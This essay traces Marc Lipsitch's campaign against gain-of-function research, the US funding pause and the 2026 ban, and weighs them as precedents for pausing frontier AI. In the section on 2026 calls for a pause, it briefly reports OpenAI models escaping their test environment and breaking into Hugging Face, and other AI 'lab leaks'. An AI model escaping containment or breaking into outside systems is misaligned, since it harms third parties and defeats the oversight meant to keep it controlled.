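# Marc Lipsitch's gain-of-function campaign as a precedent for governing frontier AI

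## Lipsitch's campaign and what became of it

Marc Lipsitch is an American epidemiologist who has campaigned since 2014 against experiments that make dangerous viruses more contagious. He worries mainly that such a virus could escape from a laboratory by accident and start a pandemic. The US government suspended funding for part of this research in 2014, lifted the suspension in 2017 and has rewritten its rules twice since then. People who write about governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now cite the dispute as a precedent. Some take it as proof that risky research can be paused, others as a warning that pauses fail. Whether the comparison holds depends on details of the biological case that brief citations leave out.

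Gain-of-function research broadly means experiments that give an organism new or stronger traits. Such experiments are common across the life sciences and most are harmless, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a history of the dispute. In the dispute, the term means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Even this narrower meaning is open to argument, because virologists apply the label to much low-risk work. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) explains that some experts therefore prefer more specific phrases such as "gain-of-function research of concern".

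Lipsitch had an even narrower target, potential pandemic pathogens, which are likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) added the condition that few people are already immune, since a virus soon runs out of people to infect when immunity is widespread. A potential pandemic pathogen is "enhanced" if it became one through an experiment.

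### The ferret experiments and the first halt

The dispute began in 2011, when two groups of scientists, working separately, announced that they had made a form of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. H5N1 kills around half of the people known to have caught it, but it spreads poorly from person to person, with only about a thousand human cases recorded in two decades.

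Both groups genetically altered the virus and tested whether it could spread between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. The ferrets were in neighbouring cages, according to Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*, and the virus passed between them in respiratory droplets. *Nature* and *Science* published the results in the spring and early summer of 2012, after a federal advisory board initially recommended against publishing them in full.

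The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both experiments. The public health argument for them was that virologists who knew which changes let H5N1 spread among mammals could judge which wild strains were most threatening and start on vaccines and surveillance early. Critics replied that the experiments had created the transmissible virus everyone feared, and that a laboratory accident could release it.

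Influenza researchers responded to the uproar with a voluntary moratorium on H5N1 transmissibility experiments in January 2012, as Yandell reported at the time in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. They ended it in January 2013, and NIH reopened its funding channels a month later, according to a timeline by the advocacy group Third World Network.

Lipsitch was not responsible for this first halt. He was already a critic of the ferret work, but the group through which the campaign ran did not exist until July 2014, about eighteen months after the influenza laboratories had gone back to work. The campaign is associated with the funding pause that the US government announced in October 2014. Unlike the first halt, which the scientists doing the experiments chose themselves, this pause was their funder's decision.

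### The summer of 2014

In May 2014 Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, an epidemiologist at Yale, published the paper that defined what the campaign opposed. They argued that the chance of an accidental release could be quantified, and that experimenters should prefer safer ways of getting the same knowledge. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of ethics for research on human subjects, which allows an experiment that endangers life only if the humanitarian benefit is large enough to justify it. Lipsitch did not predict a disaster, but he told reporters that with a possible pandemic, "even a small chance is something you have to weigh very heavily."

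Then three accidents at federal laboratories came to light in quick succession. In June, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta were exposed to anthrax because staff had not properly followed safety protocols. In July, it emerged that the CDC had accidentally sent samples contaminated with H5N1 to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Georgia. The same month, unsecured samples of smallpox virus turned up in a cardboard box in a refrigerator on the NIH campus in Maryland.

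None of these incidents involved an engineered virus, and there had been laboratory accidents before. They helped the campaign because defenders of the ferret work relied on the security of the laboratories that did it, and these failures happened at the country's leading public health institutions. One of the CDC laboratories in the anthrax accident operated at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade. In a 2015 paper that The New Atlantis quotes, Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Meira Levinson treated the episodes as evidence that mishaps could cause infections "in even the most respected laboratories." That is a fair reading, but the accidents did not show how far a ferret-adapted flu would spread among people or how valuable the experiments were.

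The Cambridge Working Group, which Lipsitch helped to found, published its consensus statement on July 14, while the accidents were still in the news. The group opened with the three incidents and added that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week on average in American academic and government laboratories. It argued that an accident with a newly created, highly transmissible strain would be much more serious than an ordinary infection (Cambridge Working Group, 2014).

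The signatories wanted experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens curtailed until there had been a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of their risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer approaches. They did not ask for an end to research on dangerous pathogens, or for any permanent ban. They proposed modelling the discussion on the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists drew up rules for recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes.

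Eighteen scientists and other experts initially backed the statement, including former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research with security risks. *ASM Statement on Dual Use Research of Concern and Biosafety* (2014), a post on a blog that followed the controversy, objected to critics who treated the group as extremists and pointed to backers such as the microbiologists Barry Bloom and David Relman, and Paul Berg and Stanley Falkow, both veterans of Asilomar.

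Opponents organised within weeks. Scientists for Science said they were confident that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely" and is essential to understanding, preventing and treating disease. They pointed to what governments had already spent on high-containment laboratories, training and regulation. They also objected to the Cambridge group's central demand, arguing that nobody can accurately assess the balance of risk and benefit in advance because the results of such research are often unexpected and build up over years. Thirty-six scientists from several countries, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, signed the statement, according to *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service.

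The two camps overlapped, and a signature on the Cambridge statement is weak evidence that the signatory wanted a halt. In a comment reproduced in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), two scientists wrote that both had signed the Cambridge statement and one had also signed the rival statement. They saw important benefits in gain-of-function work, worried about its safety and wanted the discussion that both groups were calling for, but neither supported a moratorium. Charles Stack, a charter member of the Cambridge group, did support one. In a letter included in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014), Stack endorsed Lipsitch by name and backed suspending funding until an open forum had worked through the scientific, ethical and safety questions.

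### From the funding pause to the 2026 ban

On October 17, 2014, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a review of gain-of-function research and a pause in new federal funding for such studies of influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It is hard to tell how much of this was Lipsitch's doing. The Cambridge group had asked for something very similar three months earlier. But when the advisory board met in October, its chair, Samuel Stanley, traced the calls for an assessment to the summer's accidents, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2014). Perhaps the accidents created the pressure and the campaign had a specific proposal ready.

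Lipsitch thought the pause "long overdue" and the following year defended it in Scientific American under the headline *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*. The government instead lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals.

Lipsitch kept pressing for stronger oversight. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, described the gaps in the rules after Covid-19. Only one government department had adopted the 2017 review system. A separate policy on dual-use research, meaning research meant to do good whose results could also do serious harm, applied to just 15 listed agents. Neither set of rules covered privately funded work, and the government kept the reviewers' names secret. Lipsitch and his co-authors wanted far more research to be reviewed, but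 they were explicit that this need not mean stopping the work. An independent, government-led assessment would decide whether each project should go ahead and on what conditions.

The White House issued a new policy in May 2024 that met a good part of this. According to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the policy merged the two older systems and widened the range of federally funded studies that needed special review, but was narrower than a draft that had alarmed many scientists the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. They also reported disappointment that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

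In July 2024 Lipsitch defended the policy in the same newspaper with Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins University. According to the summary in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024), they called it imperfect but the world's clearest set of rules for this kind of science, and urged Congress to extend it to all such research, whoever funds it.

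The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement for the 2024 rules. Several experts thought the wording was broad enough to stop useful studies of modest risk. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. According to a Chinese-language article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about 40 projects lost their funding or had it frozen, and roughly half of them were on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is very different from the engineered flu that started the argument.

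The replacement came on July 20, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, where earlier policies had only required review. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

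- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, uses the same seven outcomes but covers work that merely could lead to one of them. Agencies may fund it once a new independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban. Whether work is permitted therefore depends on how probable such an outcome is judged to be, and under a footnote reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits. This may be why Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, told *Science* that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive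 to too restrictive", a remark quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected more strongly, warning that the ban would impede the country's response to outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The result only partly matches what Lipsitch and colleagues asked for in 2022. They got independent review and coverage of all pathogens instead of a short list. They also got an outright ban, which they had not proposed. They had wanted privately funded research covered, but the ban does not apply to it. The government concedes in the policy that stopping such work everywhere would require legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded work in these categories, while the government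 only strongly encourages those that receive none to follow similar procedures.

Much also depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The document gives them 120 days to issue it in one passage and 180 in another, which puts the deadline in mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review board are in place.

At least one writer on AI has already gotten this sequence wrong. Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that the White House had signed an executive order in July to ban funding for gain-of-function research. The executive order dates from May 2025. A policy issued under section 4 of that order followed in July 2026, as NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) shows, and it bans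 federal funding only for the dangerous subset of this research. Borelli's article does not mention Lipsitch.

### Lipsitch on AI

Lipsitch has addressed AI directly, but only briefly and as a tool for biology. In the July 2024 essay, Lipsitch, Inglesby and Cicero said the government needs rules for computational tools such as AI, because these tools make it easier to create toxins and designer microbes. Pannu and colleagues had already touched on the subject in the 2022 *Science* article. They wanted reviewers to consider how people might misuse information from an experiment, including computational methods for designing enhanced pathogens.

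The 2026 policy's ban excludes purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the designed agent. A group of federal agencies will monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

Lipsitch's close collaborators have written about AI at greater length than he has, so readers can easily attribute more to him than this. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which Inglesby and Cicero co-wrote without Lipsitch, discusses tests of how far a general-purpose model can help people with laboratory work.

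## Research pauses as a model for pausing AI

People who cite the gain-of-function pause as a model for AI do not always say which pause they mean. In 2012 the scientists doing the experiments paused them voluntarily, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding such work. An AI company that holds back its own training run is in roughly the same position as the virologists in 2012. Neither pause is a close precedent for a government halting every AI company, because in 2014 officials only had to withhold funding.

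### How the two pauses worked

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues signed the voluntary moratorium, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The signatories included the leaders of both ferret studies, so they could stop that work themselves.

The researchers announced their voluntary pause a month after the US government had asked the journals to leave out details that could help others repeat the two studies, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). They said the pause would give time for debate. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Fouchier acknowledged that they were also worried the government might step in to stop this kind of research.

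The H5N1 pause stopped very little research. It covered work that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and the signatories also promised not to experiment with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Other influenza research could continue.

The researchers planned a 60-day pause, then extended it to allow for a review of safety and security conditions. In the autumn, three of them, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others." In January 2013 the original signatories and one more declared the moratorium over in almost the same words. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka also argued that the benefits of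 the work were greater than its risks because a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. They expected each laboratory to have approval from its government and institution before restarting, but the people who wanted to resume were also the ones who decided that the moratorium had achieved its aims.

In October 2014, the U.S. government paused funding for certain types of gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* attributes the pause to that year's laboratory accidents, which had led officials to reconsider the balance of risk and benefit. In announcing the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) still credited such studies with informing public health and preparedness. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the decision surprised many researchers and left many unsure how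 to proceed, while Lipsitch called it "really excellent news."

Officials could suspend federal funding but had to rely on voluntary cooperation for everything else. According to Newsday, they asked scientists doing this kind of work to pause whether or not they had federal funding. The funding pause applied to projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air.

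That wording probably explains why the pause did not cover a federally funded coronavirus project involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which later became central to arguments about the origin of Covid-19. The pause largely exempted work on naturally occurring viruses, and it covered a coronavirus study only if someone expected the study to produce a more dangerous version of one of the named viruses. A project that collected and altered animal coronaviruses could therefore continue as long as the scientists and their funder did not expect that result.

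A pause on AI training would face the same difficulty if it applied only to models that developers expected to be dangerous, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A limit based instead on size or general ability would be easier to check, but it would also cover harmless models.

The funding pause lasted a little over three years, during which officials commissioned an assessment of risks and benefits. The pause was much longer than the moratorium and had a clearer process for ending, through case-by-case review, but both ended with the research allowed again.

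### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then enforce.

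Near its end, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" argues that society has already "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies. A footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. The letter doesn't mention Lipsitch or his arguments. When it came out, the voluntary moratorium had been over for ten years and the funding pause for more than five, and neither had stopped gain-of-function research as a whole. Listing gain-of-function research with human cloning suggests a lasting ban that did not exist.

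Like the 2012 moratorium, the AI letter proposed a short halt to give the field time to agree on rules. But the virologists who signed in 2012 were running the experiments themselves. The AI letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May, including those of Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a few people inside AI companies, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

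No pause followed, and critics now treat this as a point against the idea of a pause. The Internet Governance Project (2026) observed that AI had become more capable and more widely used in the three years since, "yet humans are still around." This is weak evidence against the letter, because its signatories worried that machines might eventually outsmart people and did not predict that this would happen by 2026.

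Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a better objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought the proposal made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. The virologists, by contrast, already had the dangerous virus in their freezers, and there were concrete things to check, such as whether the laboratories were secure enough. Amodei thinks AI has since reached a similar point, and that today's models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong.

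### The argument from the missing ban

Others draw a much gloomier lesson from the same dispute. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked how a demonstration of dangerous AI could lead the world's governments to prevent it jointly, when they had not even banned gain-of-function research. The question concerns the research and not Lipsitch's campaign. People who share the worry spell the argument out roughly as follows:

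- Stopping gain-of-function research should be much easier than stopping AI, since few people do it and hardly anyone profits from it.
- Covid-19 gave governments an enormous warning about pandemics, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory.
- Governments went on funding the research anyway.
- A smaller disaster involving AI is therefore unlikely to make them stop something far more valuable.

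The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about threats to human survival, has also been puzzled that gain-of-function research did not slow after a pandemic it may have caused. One explanation, offered in reply to Ord, is that governments rely on experts to judge the safety of work that those experts' careers and reputations depend on. If this conflict of interest is the reason, the same worry applies to AI, because companies do much of the testing of their own models.

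The third step of the argument is out of date for the United States, which suspended federal funding for the dangerous part of this research in 2025 and banned it in 2026. According to 虎嗅网, institutions that break the 2026 policy can lose federal money and face up to five years without new federal life-science grants. The policy also cuts off funding for research on mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. No accident with mirror life has ever happened, so at least in this case officials acted on a theoretical danger alone.

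But Wentworth asked about governments acting *jointly*, and they have not done so. One government stopped funding part of the research more than five years after the pandemic began, and privately funded work remains legal. Such a delay matters a great deal for AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models can reliably complete software tasks twice as long as they could about four months earlier. If that rate held, the length would double about fifteen times in five years. The precedent seems to show that a large shock can eventually produce restrictions, but not that they would come in time or reach the companies that matter.

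Several people have objected that the argument rests on a single case. Governments can fail at something easy and still succeed at something harder. The usual example is the slow spread of nuclear weapons, because many states had far stronger reasons to want a bomb than anyone has to want a ferret-adapted flu. A proper forecast would need a set of comparable cases, not just the one that people readily recall.

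Another reply is that the United States has already treated AI more seriously than gain-of-function research by denying China advanced chips for training models, at considerable cost and disruption. These export controls show that officials will intervene in the industry, but they are meant to hold back a rival. A government might adopt them because it wants its own companies to develop AI faster.

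A stranger suggestion is that pandemics and advanced AI may affect states differently. Covid-19 was terrible for people but arguably left many governments with more power, whereas advanced AI could threaten governments themselves. That would give them a stronger reason to react, though their reaction might be harmful or random.

The pessimists reasonably reply to the nuclear example that bans seem to work best on things few powerful actors really want, and that the two superpowers had the motive and the leverage to keep the bomb from smaller states. Neither condition holds for AI, which is useful to almost everyone and makes money.

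### Money and rivals

Technological restraint looks rarer than it is, partly because weapons and machines that nobody built leave little trace in the historical record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered never produced a weapon. Three circumstances often helped when a state or company gave up a technology unilaterally: development would have been long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell before it was finished; a single institution controlled the technology; and the public disliked it.

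The ferret experiments fit this description quite well. The researchers had no product to sell, two groups led the work, NIH had helped fund both, and the accidents of 2014 made it easier to argue publicly against the work. Frontier AI fits it badly because companies sell each new model, several of them are close to the lead, and a halt by one would not stop the others.

The simplest difference between virology and frontier AI is funding. In 2014 officials could only ask privately funded virologists to stop, which was tolerable because federal money paid for so much of the field. Private companies do most of the leading American research on frontier AI, so a federal funding pause would barely affect it. A government would need to use law or other leverage over the companies, such as their access to chips.

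Commercial value also makes motives harder to judge. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June proposal for a possible pause only days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing doesn't show whether the proposal is right. A leading AI company that pauses alone could lose its position in the market, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka stood to lose about a year of experiments.

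Competition with China makes it even more important to verify a pause. The 2012 moratorium had no inspectors and did not obviously need them, because the signatories were a small group who published their results. Anthropic argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. The foreign-policy think tank CFR calls what Anthropic has in mind "an extremely complex process of AI arms control." That seems right, so arms treaties are probably a better guide to an international AI pause than anything in virology.

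### The calls of 2026

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's position in the document published on June 4. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a single company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less and mainly change who was in the lead. They used the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as their example of a successful verification regime and did not mention gain-of-function research.

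Anthropic also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The virologists' moratorium would fail this test because its signatories had no outside judge. The funding pause comes closer to passing, because the government was the judge and had said it would assess the risks and benefits before lifting the pause. However, the government could act alone only because it was also the funder.

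In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask any company to stop, and their statement does not mention gain-of-function research.

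Joe Borelli made that connection a month later, in an August 30 article in the Washington Examiner. By then the statement had 1,370 signatures, up from 1,171 in an earlier version. Borelli sees gain-of-function research as a case of experts pushing ahead without adequate safeguards, and he describes recent incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems as the industry's own "lab leaks." He takes the restrictions on that research as evidence that President Trump will intervene when risks outweigh benefits.

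Yet Borelli rejects a ban on AI development "under any circumstance." He wants companies to report dangerous incidents, federal rules on AI cyber threats to cover models used only inside companies, and eventually a way to set speed limits, provided China accepts limits too. He credits the employees with demanding global guardrails, but they asked for less than that. His plan to let the work continue under closer oversight is more like what Lipsitch and his co-authors proposed for pathogens in 2022 than like the ban he cites, though he does not mention that proposal.

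OpenAI had already paused some of its work. During a security test that summer, its models escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated incidents of its own.

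This is the closest parallel in AI to the 2012 moratorium. The people doing the work stopped part of it after a scare, fixed what they thought needed fixing and decided for themselves when to resume. Unlike the virologists, OpenAI had written down a capability threshold in advance, but the halt applied only to OpenAI. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment here means making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

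Amodei's September essay went beyond the employees' request. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. But he said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits instead. This is in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did. Perhaps the two are consistent if he doubts that rivals will ever verifiably pause, but he also objects to pausing itself, because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first.

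Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied on December 1 that Amodei had not gone far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland expects many years of slowdown to be necessary, far longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. The virologists went back to work when they judged their laboratories ready, but under Lifland's plan the United States might resume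 before anyone had made AI safe, because a rival had refused to slow down.

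## Weighing risk against benefit

The US government paused funding in 2014 for a risk-benefit assessment, which compares a project's expected harm with its expected gain before anyone decides whether to allow it. That December, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby published an example of how to calculate the harm. Their method is simple enough to try on AI, but it relies on accident records, which don't exist for most of the dangers people fear from AI.

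### The estimate

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied together the chance that a laboratory infects someone in a given year, the chance that this infection spreads around the world, and the number of people the resulting pandemic would kill.

They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from American accident reports on "select agents", a government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories at biosafety level 3 had four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They took the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak from a published simulation, which put it at 10 to 20%, while simpler models gave 5 to 60%. To estimate deaths, they assumed that a new flu would infect the same share of the world's 7 billion people as past pandemics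 had. It might kill 1% of those infected if the virus was greatly weakened, or 60% if it was as lethal as H5N1 is in known human cases.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Global spread after an infection | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Share of those infected who die | 1% | 60% | 60 |

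Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby concluded that a year of gain-of-function work on potential pandemic pathogens in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The expected toll is an average over all possible outcomes, and in almost every year the actual toll would be zero.

The range is so wide mainly because the fatality rate varies by a factor of 60, and nobody can know it before the virus exists. The paper also mistakenly puts the death toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, when its own inputs multiply to about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The low figure for expected deaths is still about right, because 0.01% of 17 million is 1,700.

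The expected death toll also depends on which accident record is used. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours worked, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, the expected toll was between 10,000 and over 10 million deaths per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might overstate or understate the risk. Flu laboratories often have better containment than average and vaccinate their staff, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look too low, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

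Rozell pointed out in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths has the same expected toll as a 99.9% chance of one death, but few people would treat the two alike. For the same reason, the chance of a pandemic and its size are more informative separately than multiplied together.

### Fouchier's answer

Lipsitch presented these figures at a symposium in December 2014. Fouchier responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Lipsitch replied that anyone with better information should challenge his numbers and provide better ones.

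Fouchier did so the next month. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore put the risk at less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years, and reduced it further for the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam:

- a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs;
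- a factor of about 3 for vaccination, and another 5 for antiviral drugs after any exposure;
- a factor of 100 on the chance of spread, because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus;
- another 100 for quarantine, and 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

Fouchier calculated that, in a laboratory ten people could enter, an infection would spread beyond the infected worker far less often than once in 33 billion years. That is roughly 40 million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply. The gap comes entirely from different estimates of the chances of infection and spread. Fouchier also thought a 60% fatality rate unrealistic, but the fatality rate doesn't affect his 33-billion-year figure.

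Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual precautions worked, and called his factors conservative. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary and disputed most of the rest. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.15% a year (three divided by 2,044), barely below their original 0.2%. That original rate also came from laboratories that already used vaccines and drugs against many of their pathogens, so Fouchier had partly double-counted this protection. They thought vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred.

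Lipsitch and Inglesby's best objection was that accidents can happen outside the laboratory doing the research. In three recent accidents at the CDC, staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. The recipients had no reason to be vaccinated, take antivirals or go into quarantine. One such mistake defeats several of the safeguards Fouchier counted, but he multiplied their effects as though each would still work when the others had failed. His estimate of 33 billion years is therefore not credible. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that his laboratory was probably safer than average, but neither side had the data to say by how much.

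Fouchier's point about ferrets also weakened his own side's case. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that if only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high. But health officials who used the results to identify threatening wild strains would pick the wrong ones at least three times out of four. Fouchier answered that scientists can use ferrets, like laboratory mice, to learn how a process works even when the details don't carry over to humans. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments as basic science, but a weaker defence of using them to predict pandemics.

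### Benefits, alternatives and consent

Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed comparing two ways of spending the same money, without trying to put a number on the benefits. One includes the dangerous experiments, and the other spends the money for those experiments on other flu research, vaccines or surveillance. Only the difference between the two counts as a benefit of the dangerous work. The replacement research would also have the unexpected benefits that defenders often cite.

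In their earlier paper, Lipsitch and Galvani had described possible replacements. Scientists could model viral proteins on computers, test single proteins in a dish, use viruses that cannot reproduce, or alter seasonal flu strains to which most people already have some immunity. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that these methods were usually cheaper and could test many more mutations. Testing more of them matters because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When researchers put the mutations from the ferret work into more recent H5N1 strains, the viruses did not bind well to human receptors. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that fully understanding transmission would eventually require work with whole viruses.

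Defenders thought this understated the experiments' benefits. Making the virus was the only way to prove that H5N1 could spread between mammals after a few mutations. The CDC also used mutations from the ferret work to judge how worrying new strains were, and sent teams to Cambodia partly because of those mutations. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether the findings had improved such decisions, since no one had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance.

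In 2014, according to The New Atlantis, Arturo Casadevall, Don Howard and Michael Imperiale argued more generally that knowledge itself should count as a benefit alongside its practical uses, even though its value is almost impossible to quantify. They thought the total benefit might then justify taking more risk than people otherwise would. Knowledge clearly has some value, but if nobody can say how much, it could justify almost any experiment. Rozell pointed out that the two sides could also draw opposite conclusions from scientists' inability to predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. Critics said this made the work useless for now, while defenders said it was the reason to continue.

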